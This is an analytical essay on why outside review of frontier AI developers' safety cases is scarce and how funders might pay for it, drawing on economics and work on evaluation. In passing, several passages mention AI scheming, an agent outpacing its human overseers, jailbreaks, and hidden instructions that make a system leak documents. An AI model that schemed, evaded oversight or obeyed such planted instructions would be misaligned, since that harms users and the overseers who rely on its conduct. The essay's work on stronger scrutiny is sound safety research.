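# Why AI safety arguments get too little independent scrutiny, and how to fund more

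## What AI safety arguments are and who checks them now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI systems publish safety arguments, which give their reasons and evidence for believing that those systems are safe enough to release. Outsiders can rarely judge these arguments for themselves, because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

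Scrutiny means independent work to find out whether a safety argument holds, and it can confirm the argument or refute it. When an argument survives a serious attempt to break it, the developer and everyone who relies on the system benefit.

### The parts of a safety case

The most explicit kind of safety argument is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying safety engineering to AI. They spread after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, showing that a system was safe had mostly meant following design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow the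 rules without ever assessing the safety of the whole system.

A safety case has four parts. The claim is the outcome that the developer says it has achieved. The evidence is whatever tests, trials and records bear on the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the one to the other. The setting is the set of conditions under which all this holds. Here is a small invented case, for a model that a developer wants to sell through a website:

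- Claim: the model does not make it meaningfully easier for an amateur to break into a company's network.
- Setting: customers reach the model only through the developer's website, with its content filters switched on, for the next six months.
- Evidence: sixty amateurs spent two days attacking a practice network. Of the thirty who had the model, four got in. Of the thirty who had only a search engine, three did.
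- Argument: if the model were of real help to amateurs, the group that had it would have done clearly better, and it did not.

A reader can accept every number in this case and still reject it. The argument assumes that a trial of this size would detect real help from the model. Suppose the model doubles an amateur's chance of breaking in, from 10% to 20%. Thirty people with a 20% chance each would still produce four or fewer break-ins about one time in four, so the trial is weak evidence against a doubling. The argument also assumes that two days is long enough, though a determined intruder may have months. A specific doubt like these, which would break a step in the case if true, is called a defeater. If the developer later lets customers retrain the model on their own data, the trial no longer applies to the product they are using.

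Buhl and colleagues sketch a fuller example but do not vouch for it. Its claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The supporting argument is that the model is not capable enough to do harm on that scale even if it tried, and the evidence is a series of tests for particular dangerous abilities. The example includes a margin for the improvements that better prompting and tools might bring within a year. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. It is unclear how anyone would demonstrate a probability that small.

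The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is assumed to be unsafe at the start. Some safety engineers distrust safety cases altogether. They say that good ones are so hard to write and review that the usual result is false confidence. Cases that no competent outsider has examined are especially vulnerable to this criticism. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

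Several other kinds of document resemble a safety case. One is the risk report, a developer's published assessment of the risks of its models. A risk report often has much the same structure as a safety case, and a reviewer can examine its argument in the same way. But a developer can conclude in a risk report that a risk is serious, whereas a safety case is by definition an argument that the system is safe enough.

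A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. A score on it is evidence, but somebody still has to argue what it shows about safety. A model that fails 80% of a set of hacking exercises may be harmless, or the 20% it passes may be the ones that matter. A company's general assurance that it tests thoroughly and takes safety seriously is even less useful to an outsider, because no particular finding would contradict it.

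A safety framework is more substantial. It is a developer's standing plan for assessing and limiting the risks of all its models. In most frameworks, the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability and promises extra precautions for models that exceed them. A developer can show that it followed its plan without showing that the plan was good enough, so a safety case, according to Buhl and colleagues, has to explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy.

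### Four kinds of checking

People often confuse four jobs that outsiders do: red-teaming a product, evaluating a model, reviewing an argument and auditing a company. The jobs need different kinds of access, which Brundage and colleagues name as follows. Black-box access means sending a system inputs and reading its outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the system's workings, such as the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). White-box access extends to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and its internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, logs, company documents, and versions of the model that customers never see.

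Red-teaming is trying to make a system or a safeguard fail in order to learn how it fails. Black-box access is often enough for testing a product already on sale. The bigger obstacle may be legal, because red-teaming can violate the developer's terms of use, in which case researchers need a promise that the developer will not take action against them. Special treatment can also spoil a test. For example, a red-teamer on a list of approved testers may not be able to learn whether the developer would notice an ordinary user splitting a harmful project across several innocent-looking accounts. Successful attempts are more informative than failed ones, because the worst behaviour testers find shows that the system can behave at least that badly, while failing to find worse behaviour does not rule it out.

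An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of companies, but the narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the four jobs. Evaluators need at least black-box access with control over the model's settings. If a model refuses dangerous questions, they learn little about whether it could answer them, so evaluators of dangerous abilities also want a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse, and permission to retrain the model themselves. The chain of thought helps them judge whether a model behaved well for the right reasons.

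A reviewer of a safety argument may never use the model. They check whether the evidence, assuming it is reported accurately, supports the claim in the stated setting, and whether the developer has overlooked anything that would undermine the argument. They need the full text (including anything redacted from the public version), the test reports behind it, and staff who will answer questions.

An audit examines a company's activities, records and statements to check whether the statements are accurate and whether the company meets the relevant standards. Of the four jobs, it needs the most outside-the-box access, such as logs, records of who approved what, and interviews with employees. The "frontier AI auditing" that Brundage and colleagues propose is broader and would include much of the other three jobs. In January 2026 they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's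 safety culture.

The invented hacking case shows why the differences matter. Red-teamers might fail to get past the website's filters, and evaluators might repeat the trial and get the same numbers, but the argument would still be weak if two days was too short. The argument could also be sound as written even though the developer had quietly switched the filters off for its largest customers. An auditor with the logs would be best placed to discover that.

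One organisation can do several of these jobs. METR is an American non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. In the first half of 2026 it evaluated an OpenAI model before release, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report, and had a staff member spend three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Brundage and colleagues observe that, across the field, outsiders mostly take measurements and seldom verify specific claims, partly because developers have made few claims specific enough to verify.

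### The people who do it now

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of the most advanced AI. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially fewer resources.

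Newer figures are of the same order of magnitude. An August 2026 Chinese report relaying a Business Insider story, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), put METR's staff at 35. METR itself lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still reported "over 100" technical staff, and it has a budget of £66 million a year. The estimate for Apollo may now be low. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), the company was recruiting in London and San Francisco and hoped to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of the year.

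These headcounts overstate how much checking goes on. Apollo's update ranks evaluations second among its research priorities, behind the study of how "scheming" (an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals) arises, and other Apollo staff build a commercial monitoring product or work on policy. The AI Security Institute researches subjects ranging from cyberattacks to political persuasion, advises ministers and awards grants. Brundage and colleagues do not separately count the people whose main work is finding faults in developers' arguments, but these people can only be a fraction of the few hundred.

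Some smaller organisations specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Transluce favours white-box methods, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards. In December 2025, eight organisations, all based in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Developers can also hire conventional security auditors, whose profession is large and mature but has much less experience with problems peculiar to AI, such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

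More money may not enlarge this workforce quickly. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, said in the story that 金融界 relayed that METR can raise the funds it needs but is short of people, even with salaries of up to $503,000 on offer. METR is well known, and a less prominent organisation might find it harder to raise money. But if the shortage of people is general, a funder who just gives more to the existing bodies will partly be bidding up pay for the same few candidates.

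Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate a confidential contract for each evaluation, and regulators and the public usually don't see its terms on scope, access or the right to publish. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. Brundage and colleagues also list more mundane problems, such as tight limits on the number of queries and developers updating the model halfway through the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with outside evaluators, Google DeepMind discloses less about its own, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

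Nearly all of this work depends on the developer's consent. Evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues worry that this could soften evaluators' conclusions, though they cite no case in which it did. Even METR, which has accepted no funding from AI companies, relies on them for access and for large amounts of free model use.

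Outside evaluators have gained deeper access during 2026. In January, the deepest access Brundage and colleagues could cite, beyond ordinary querying of a model, was some non-public documentation, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team of six from Apollo is spending four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, and will publish two reports, with the right to explain what its findings can and cannot establish. Both arrangements exist because the developer agreed to them, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

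Governments also lack guaranteed access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute got its access back after 17 days.

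## Why too little scrutiny is paid for

Many people would benefit from a competent check of a developer's safety argument, but few of them pay for one. The theory of public goods, which economists developed to explain similar shortages in lighthouses, national defence and scientific research, explains a good part of the shortage in AI. But a funder who relied on it alone would spend money on some problems that funding cannot solve.

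### Many small benefits and one large bill

Suppose ten companies are each considering building a product on the same AI system, and a competent review of its safety case would cost $400,000. Each company would gain $150,000 from the review, because it would either avoid a bad purchase or go ahead with fewer precautions of its own. Together they would gain $1.5 million. But a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $250,000, so none of them pays for the review. If the ten split the cost equally, each would pay $40,000 and have a net gain of $110,000.

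In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule for such cases, which concerns what economists now call public goods. By his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods*, one person's use of a public good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave later added a second condition, that nobody can easily stop non-payers from using the good. A review that anyone can read online meets both conditions.

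A sandwich is worth making if one person values it at more than it costs. A public good serves everybody at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the sum of what all its users would gain. If b₁ is the benefit to the first user, b₂ the benefit to the second, and so on up to the nth, the good is worth buying when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c,

where c is the cost. In the example the sum is $1.5 million and c is $400,000, so the review passes easily, even though every single b is smaller than c.

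Samuelson's rule also limits how much scrutiny is worth buying. Suppose a follow-up review would cost another $400,000 but be worth only $30,000 to each of the ten companies. The total benefit would be $300,000, which is less than the cost, so the companies should not buy it.

As few as three of the ten companies could split the cost of the review and still profit, since each would pay $133,333 for something worth $150,000 to it. But every company would rather be one of the seven that pay nothing. Ten companies that knew each other might sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all ten do. Such a contract is much harder to arrange when the beneficiaries include thousands of small customers and members of the public who have never heard of the system.

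An organiser who tried to bill each beneficiary fairly would also struggle to get honest answers about what the review is worth to them. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's remark that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". If the organiser charges companies according to the value they report, they will name low figures. If each says $30,000, the total is $300,000, and a very worthwhile review looks like a waste of money. If the organiser promises not to charge them, they have reason to exaggerate instead. Hammond observes in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson proved that a best level of spending exists but left no workable method of finding it. In practice, a funder has to estimate the value of a review without much help from the people who would benefit.

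Samuelson's early critics objected that hardly anything governments buy is a pure public good. Stephen Enke pointed out in 1955 that hospitals, libraries and police forces serve each person worse when more people use them. Samuelson agreed, and called his model a polar case. AI scrutiny is also only partly a public good. Any number of people can read a reviewer's report, but the reviewer can't spend the same week on two companies' safety cases.

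Developers can also keep reports confidential, and then the second condition fails. Economists call something a "club good" if many people can share it but its owner can exclude people, such as a film in a cinema. A confidential review that a few large customers pay to see is a club good, and a market in such reviews could exist. But if the developer fixes a flaw because of the review, everyone the flaw could have harmed is safer, including people who neither paid for the review nor saw it, and nobody can charge for that benefit.

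In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety measures in general: a company pays the full cost of being careful but captures only part of the benefit, and both companies and countries can wait for others to act. They note an exception for parties that gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, and Britain seems to be an example, since its AI Security Institute's budget is small compared with what a rich country could lose in a serious AI accident. The theory therefore predicts that the largest beneficiaries will pay for roughly as much scrutiny as suits their own interests, which is less than the benefit to the whole world would justify.

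### The trouble with selling a finding

A reviewer who tried to avoid the problem by checking a safety case at their own expense would have difficulty selling the results. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

A reviewer might discover that a developer set its content filters more strictly during a safety trial than in the product it sells, and offer this finding to a customer for $100,000. The customer can't judge whether the finding is worth the money if the reviewer says only that there is a serious flaw, but once the reviewer mentions the filters, the customer has the finding for free. Even if one customer pays, that customer can pass the finding on to the other nine at no cost.

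Arrow suggests that a buyer in this position may go by the average value of similar information in the past, which means relying on reputation. This keeps established reviewers in business, but it undervalues exceptional findings, and a newcomer with no record has very little to sell.

Reviewers who do manage to charge for access create a further loss. Suppose the review of the ten companies' system sells for $50,000 a copy, and eight buyers cover its cost. A charity that would gain $20,000 from reading it won't buy it, even though another copy would cost nothing to make. Arrow argued more generally that information does the most good when it is free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it.

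Risk also discourages reviewers. They cannot know in advance whether two months of work will turn up anything, and most people and firms dislike gambling on that scale. Insurance would not help much, because a reviewer who gets paid for finding nothing has less reason to look hard. Arrow describes the same problem with fire insurance, which weakens the owner's motive to prevent fires.

He concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not have to make a profit, would need to finance research. He also noticed that military buyers already dealt with the problem by paying contractors' costs plus a fee. What they bought was close to a professional service, in which the seller promises their best judgement but no particular result. A funder who commissions a safety review likewise pays for the reviewer's time before anyone knows what the review will find, so the paradox of selling a finding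 does not arise.

When the reviewer reports that the safety case holds up, the funder cannot easily tell how carefully the reviewer looked for flaws. Arrow thought that contractors would stay honest partly because future contracts depended on past performance. That incentive is weaker for safety reviews than for aircraft, because a flaw the reviewer missed may not come to light for years, if ever.

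Arrow's paradox also applies more to bad news than to good. A flaw usually takes a few sentences to describe, and the description is easy to copy. A favourable review is valuable to the developer largely because it carries the reviewer's name, which the reviewer can withhold without payment. We should therefore expect a market in endorsements to develop more readily than a market in criticisms.

### When any one party could do it alone

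Some checks are cheap enough that a single beneficiary would profit from doing them alone. If the check in the earlier example cost $75,000 and were still worth $150,000 to each of the ten companies, any of them would gain by doing it. But each would gain more if another company did it, so the check may still not happen.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a simple game. In it, a company should check if nobody else will and hold back if somebody else will, but it has to decide without knowing what the others will do. In the textbook free-rider problem, by contrast, holding back is a player's best choice whatever the others do.

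Let n be the number of parties, b the benefit that each receives if anyone checks, and c the cost to a party that does the checking, with c smaller than b. Since the parties are all in the same position, assume that each holds back with the same probability, q. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the standard solution, which takes four steps:

1. A party that checks ends up with b − c for certain.
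2. A party that holds back gets b unless all the other n − 1 parties hold back as well. The probability of that is q^(n−1), so the party can expect b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
3. A party will leave its choice to chance only if both options are equally good. Setting b − c equal to b × (1 − q^(n−1)) and simplifying gives q^(n−1) = c/b.
4. Nobody checks if all n parties hold back, which has probability q^n. From step 3, q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and so q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

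In the example, c/b is 0.5. The table shows the formula's results for groups of different sizes. The last column shows the results if a funder pays half the cost of the check, which lowers c/b to 0.25.

| Parties | Chance that a given party checks | Chance that nobody checks | Chance that nobody checks, with half the cost subsidised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 13% |
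| 5 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 25% |

Adding companies that could pay for a check makes it less likely that any of them will, for the reason given in step 3. For a company to be willing to pay, the chance that all the others hold back has to equal c/b, however many others there are. The chance that nobody checks is c/b multiplied by the chance that this company also holds back, which is close to 1 in a large group.

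Each company can expect b − c, or $75,000, which is no more than it would get by doing the check itself. If everyone knew that one particular company would check, that company would still get $75,000 and the other nine would get $150,000 each. So in this version of the problem, making one company responsible works as well as a subsidy and costs less.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) considers a fairer version of this arrangement, in which several people may offer to act but only one of them is chosen to do it. The chance that nobody acts still rises with the size of the group.

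Experiments support only part of this theory. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, for real money, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In groups of three with the €5 cost, 31% volunteered, almost exactly as predicted. In a group of 103 with the same cost, 21% volunteered, compared with a prediction of less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

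The two largest sizes had only one group each at each cost, so the big groups' perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. But Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a similar pattern. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups less often ended up with no volunteer, which contradicts it. Allowing for some randomness in people's choices was enough to explain the departure from the theory. If everyone has even a small chance of acting for reasons outside the model, a large group will nearly always contain somebody who acts. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, also notes that large groups that have overcome free-riding are not hard to find.

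The failures in Kopányi-Peuker's experiment were in the groups of three. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. This is only a loose guide to AI, since pressing a button for a few euros is very different from spending months on a safety case. Still, the larger groups resemble the thousands of people who can try to make a public chatbot misbehave, which takes an evening and which someone always does. The groups of three resemble the handful of organisations with the skill and access to examine a confidential safety case, which is expensive compared with anything they gain from it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to worry that safety cases, unlike public chatbots, will go unchecked.

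### Obstacles that a subsidy leaves in place

A rich enough funder could end the free-riding by paying for all the scrutiny itself. But the shortage also has causes unrelated to who pays, and several of them would remain no matter how much money was spent on reviewers.

| Cause of the shortage | Can outside money fix it alone? |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit wait for others to pay | Yes |
| Findings are hard to sell | Mostly, if the funder pays for time in advance |
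| Skilled reviewers are few | Slowly, by paying for training |
| Customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones | Partly |
| Critics run legal and career risks | Partly |
| The developer controls access | No |
| Reviewers need the developer's goodwill | No |
| Losses from a missed flaw fall on outsiders | No |

The ten companies could raise the full $1.5 million and still not get a review, because the developer can refuse to show anyone its unpublished test results. Those whose business or permission the developer needs have the leverage to demand access. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to include auditing requirements in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

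A grant cannot buy goodwill either. Even a reviewer with permanent funding needs to be welcome next year among the people whose work they review. They might soften a conclusion or, more innocently, choose questions that are unlikely to embarrass anyone. A funder would find that choice of questions very hard to detect.

Legal risk discourages people who work without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which are promises or laws that protect researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A funder can pay for lawyers, but only a developer or a legislature can grant this protection.

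Career risk is harder to document, and the argument for it is mostly common sense. Frontier developers would like to hire people who can find faults in their reasoning, and some of those people will want to keep the option of working there. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. Such a rule would protect the independence of reviews, but it would also make reviewing a less attractive career. A funder can compensate for that with long contracts and good pay.

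The hardest cause to fix is that most of the people who would suffer from a missed flaw don't decide whether to look for it. Suppose a $400,000 review has a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise do $20 million of damage. The review is worth $2 million to society. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the review is worth $200,000 to the developer, which is half its price. Buying the review would make commercial sense only if the developer would bear more than a fifth of the damage.

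If a philanthropist pays for the review and it finds the flaw, the developer still stands to lose only $2 million. It therefore has no financial reason to make a $3 million repair, even though the repair would prevent $20 million of harm. Publishing the finding might shame the developer into acting, and a law that made it pay for more of the damage would give it a direct reason to.

The pressure is greater because customers can't judge quality. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which careful developers bear the cost of their precautions while careless ones spend less and make similar claims. Published reviews could change this by showing which claims are true, but they would also have to cover the careless developers, who are the least likely to agree to them.

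### The case that scrutiny is not underprovided

Someone might object that lighthouses and armies may need public money but scrutiny of AI safety arguments does not, because AI companies and their customers are rich and nearly everyone involved has a private reason to want the truth.

Developers have several reasons to want outside review. It may catch a problem before it becomes an expensive incident, reassure a hesitant government agency, or supply evidence of reasonable care if a case comes to court. It also guards against the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress doubts. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found problems in pre-release tests and that developers then fixed them. Customers who deploy a system want protection against a later charge of negligence. Insurers need information about risks to price policies, and investors need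 it to value companies. Rivals have perhaps the most straightforward motive, and they have the skill and money to act on it.

These motives explain why private companies get any outside checking when no general law compels it. But most of them are motives for something narrower than scrutiny. A developer that wants to reassure customers or to have evidence for a court wants a favourable report, and gains little from a reviewer who keeps digging once the report is good enough for that purpose. A customer will pay to learn about failures that would hurt its own business, but has much less reason to pay for a study of whether the system could help a stranger make a weapon.

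Insurers look like better candidates, since they lose money when things go wrong. But an insurer can also protect itself by refusing to cover the risk, and then it has no further reason to study it. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude harms from AI altogether. Rival developers can test one another's public products as freely as anybody, but no developer will show its main competitor an unredacted safety case. A rival that relies on the same methods may also prefer not to publicize their weaknesses.

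Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, made a more radical version of the objection, arguing that people may spend too much on acquiring information. Earlier economists had emphasised that whoever produces information captures only part of its value. Hirshleifer pointed out that someone can also profit by learning something first and trading on it, which adds nothing to anyone else's welfare.

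His main example is a community in which everyone owns the same claim to next year's corn, which is 200 units in one state of the world (say, good weather) and 80 in the other. People can trade these claims in advance but cannot change what they grow. One person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He sells his claim to the 80 bad-weather units, which he alone knows to be worthless, and uses the money to buy 133 more units of good-weather corn. He ends up with 333 units, and the others have 133 fewer between them. If everyone had heard the forecast at the same time, prices would have adjusted immediately and each person would still have had 200 units. The forecast was very valuable to the person who kept it secret but worth nothing to the community, so any effort to obtain it was wasted.

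Disagreement can make the waste larger. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to stage and yields knowledge about horses worth $5 to society. An owner who is certain his horse will win expects to make $90 from betting, which is not enough to pay for the race. Two such owners, each certain of his own horse, will gladly pay for it together.

Hirshleifer's argument does not show that scrutiny in general is oversupplied. His result about corn assumes that people can do nothing with the forecast except trade on it. He says that once people can change what they produce, public information has social value, and there "may or may not be" too much spending on it. Learning of an AI safety flaw before release is useful in the same way, because the developer can delay the release or repair the system.

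Private profit is a poor guide to which scrutiny is worth having. An investor who discovers that a listed developer's safety claims are weak can bet against its shares and then publish the evidence, which benefits everyone. But the investor's profit depends on how far the share price falls, and Hirshleifer finds no necessary connection between such price movements and the benefit to society. The same investor would pay well to learn a regulator's decision one day before the announcement, which helps nobody else, and would ignore a grave flaw in a system too obscure to affect the price. A reviewer who sees confidential evidence generally could not legally trade on it.

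### Quick commentary and slow confirmation

Hirshleifer's argument is strongest for quick public commentary. When a developer releases a new model, the first person to get appalling output from it gets the attention, and the tenth gets almost none. If all ten were going to find the same trick within a day, most of their effort only affects which of them gets the attention. This resembles Kopányi-Peuker's largest low-cost group, in which about 22 people each paid €5 for a result that one of them could have secured alone. Some repetition is useful because it shows that a failure was not a fluke, but a funder has little reason to pay for more of it.

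Slow, confidential review takes months of skilled labour and requires the developer's permission, and confidentiality may prevent the reviewer from publishing the most interesting parts. These obstacles seem to limit how much of it is done. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products that anybody can use.

Reviews that confirm the developer's claim are probably the scarcest. Nobody becomes well known for writing one, and short-sellers and rivals gain nothing from it. Yet a confirmation can be worth as much as a refutation, because each of the ten companies in the original example might gain its $150,000 by going ahead with a system it would otherwise have avoided. Developers have a reason to pay for confirmations, but outsiders have an equally good reason to discount any that the developer paid for.

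It is much harder to say how large the shortage is. Samuelson's rule requires comparing the value of the next review with its cost, and we cannot do that just by counting the few hundred specialists. METR is short of people rather than money. If other well-known reviewers are too, free-riding no longer holds them back, though it would help to explain why so few people trained for the work before anyone offered to pay for it.

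## Choosing which claims to check and what a check is worth

A funder who can pay for only a few reviews has to choose which of developers' many safety statements to check. Some are so vague that no finding could contradict them, so the funder's first step is to turn a broad assurance into a claim that a reviewer could find to be wrong.

### From a broad assurance to a checkable claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a broad claim, that a system "is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". Suppose the system leaks a customer's merger plans. The developer could reply that one leak in a million documents is acceptable, that the customer was using an old version, or that nobody had approved the customer's environment. A checkable version, with invented details, might read:

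> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the chance that version 3.1 of the system discloses confidential text to an outsider, costing any customer more than $1 million, is below 1 in 1,000. This applies to customers who use it inside the developer's own document software, where it can read files but cannot send email or open web pages.

The new claim defines a harm, a system, a setting, a threshold and an expiry date. If a claim doesn't define the harm, reviewers have to make up their own definition, as the outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case did for "severe harm".

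*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a longer example. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. RobotCorp claims that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The company defines the system by its model version, permissions and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools).

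RobotCorp counts harm over the robots' whole life, because faulty code written in March could injure someone years later. A claim therefore needs both a period over which harm counts and a period over which the argument remains valid.

The threshold is the hardest part to justify. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 threshold as an open doubt about their own example. Some developers may prefer a comparative threshold, such as being at least as safe as the previous version. That is easier to test, but a dangerous system would pass if its predecessor was equally dangerous.

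A reviewer usually can't observe a small probability directly. Six months without a leak would not establish that the chance of one was below 1 in 1,000, since a system with a 1 in 100 chance would probably get through six months too. The reviewer has to test the narrower claims that support the estimate, for example that the system obeyed hidden instructions to leak a document's contents in fewer than five of the 10,000 documents that contained them. RobotCorp's case also divides its allowance of risk among causes, with 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the agent and another 1 in 40,000 for honest mistakes. A funder could pay for a review of either part alone, but the division works only if every route to harm belongs to exactly one part.

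Expiry dates may need to be short. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They estimated that after about five weeks without a fresh evaluation, the firm could not tell whether the agent's reliability had shifted by as much as it did around the firm's largest update, even if the firm had released no update in the meantime. The estimate is imprecise (1 to 21 weeks) and comes from a single product. A specific event can also make a claim expire early. Buhl and colleagues suggest a new jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, as one such event.

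### Four kinds of flaw

The best way to pay reviewers depends on what it takes to confirm the flaws they might find. The table sorts flaws on that basis, with examples from the invented safety case about amateur hackers.

| Kind of flaw | Example | What it takes to confirm | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible failure | A certain phrasing gets hacking advice past the website's filters | An ordinary customer's account | Bounty |
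| Error in published evidence | The results leave out two amateurs who broke in with the model's help | The data, code or statistics | Fixed payment for rechecking |
| Gap in reasoning | Two days is too short to represent a determined intruder | Expert judgement | Prize or subsidised adversarial review |
| Inside fact | The developer switched the filters off for its largest customers | Company records or staff | Audit mandate |

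Reproducible failures suit a bounty because a judge can repeat the failure and quickly settle whether the finder has earned the money. The funder does not need to know in advance who is likely to succeed, and pays nothing for unsuccessful attempts. But the judge needs to know exactly what to repeat. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

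A fixed payment works better than a bounty for finding errors in published evidence, because someone who rechecks every figure and finds no mistakes has done useful work but would earn nothing from a bounty. The cost is also fairly predictable when the data and code are already available. Such errors are common. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were flawed. Most of these errors came from rounding or transcription and may not have changed any conclusion, so someone still has to judge which ones matter.

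Gaps in reasoning are harder to price. In part of its case, RobotCorp assumes that an AI agent under human oversight would need great stealth to do serious harm. But the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond, and then it would not need stealth. No quick test would settle this. If a developer owed a bounty for every gap it accepted, it would have a reason to reject good criticisms, and critics would have a reason to submit dozens of weak ones.

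A prize avoids some of this trouble by paying only for the criticisms that judges consider best. It is most useful for published arguments, where the decisive objection may come from a field the funder would not think to consult. A subsidised review is better for confidential arguments, and for long ones, because few people will spend months reviewing an argument for only a chance of winning.

Claims that depend on internal records suit an audit mandate because money alone cannot buy access to those records. An auditor's right to see them has to come from a law or a contract.

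A doubt may move from one kind to another. The objection that two days is too short begins by pointing to a gap in the reasoning, but if somebody ran a two-month trial and published the results, others could recheck them for a fixed payment.

### The value of a check

The previous section valued a review by multiplying the chance of catching a flaw by the damage it would prevent. A fuller version separates the things that have to happen before a review does any good:

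value of a check = p × d × c × L − cost

- p is the chance that the claim has a serious flaw.
- d is the detection rate, the chance that this review would find the flaw if it exists. A funder can estimate it by planting known flaws.
- c is the chance that the finding would change somebody's decision.
- L is the loss that the changed decision would avoid.

L has to account for the chance that a flawed system never causes an accident. If a flaw has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $1.1 billion accident, the expected loss is $55 million. Subtracting $5 million for the delay and repair leaves an L of $50 million.

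Suppose also that p is 0.2, d is 0.4 and c is 0.5. The review then has an 8% chance of finding a serious flaw and a 4% chance of both finding one and changing the decision. It is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $50 million = $2 million, or $1.6 million after a fee of $400,000.

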